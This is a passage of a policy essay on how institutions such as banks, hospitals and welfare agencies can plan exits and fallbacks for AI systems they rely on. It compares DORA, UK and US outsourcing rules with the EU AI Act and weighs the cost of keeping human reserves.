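Fifteen working days is three weeks, while the Pentagon took more than seven months to replace Claude. An authority could therefore force a system off the market long before the institutions that use it had a replacement. The Act places no general duty on those institutions to prepare a fallback. It mentions backup plans only as one way for a provider to make a system more robust.

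Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and similar financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must let them leave the service without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming clients. They must identify alternatives and plan how to move their data. A language model that a bank uses over the internet to check payments for fraud would normally fall under this rule. DORA also requires exit plans to be "sufficiently tested", but it is arguable whether talking through the plan in a meeting is enough.

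Britain and the United States have similar expectations for banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, expects an exit plan for every important outsourcing contract, including a plan for a "stressed exit" if the supplier collapses. In 2023 US banking regulators issued joint guidance on planning for the end of a supplier relationship, though it doesn't have the force of law. None of these rules covers a hospital's scan-reading tool or a welfare agency's risk scores.

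### What preparation costs

Spare capacity is expensive because institutions pay for it even in years when they don't use it. Suppose the scan-reading tool lets a hospital manage with five radiologists instead of ten. If it keeps two of the other five as a reserve, it gives up 40% of its savings on salaries, money that might have paid for nurses. But those two radiologists could stay in practice by re-reading a random sample of the scans that the tool marked as clear. They would also catch some missed tumours, which are hard to find from the tool's own log.

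Fallbacks also decay, often without anyone noticing. A provider retires the older model, or the second supplier changes its output format. The radiologist who remembers how the department used to divide up the scans takes another job. Regular tests catch these problems but take staff time, so it can be reasonable to let the fallback for a minor tool lapse.

The broadest objection is that exit duties could keep useful systems off the market, as Saver and Saver fear for implants. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. Raposo is objecting to the Act's overall burden rather than to exit duties, but a new duty would add to that burden.

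But an easier exit can also make institutions more willing to try AI. In the earlier example of a hospital's five-year trial, a stopping cost of 50 wiped out the expected gain. A fallback that cut the stopping cost to 10 would raise the expected gain to 15, so the hospital would have good reason to try the tool if the fallback cost less than 15.

An office that uses AI only to draft letters needs no fallback beyond staff who can write. Regulators could limit exit duties to systems whose sudden loss would endanger people or cut off their income. They would have to review which systems qualify every few years, though, because a tool that ten radiologists could easily do without is much harder to give up once five of them have left.
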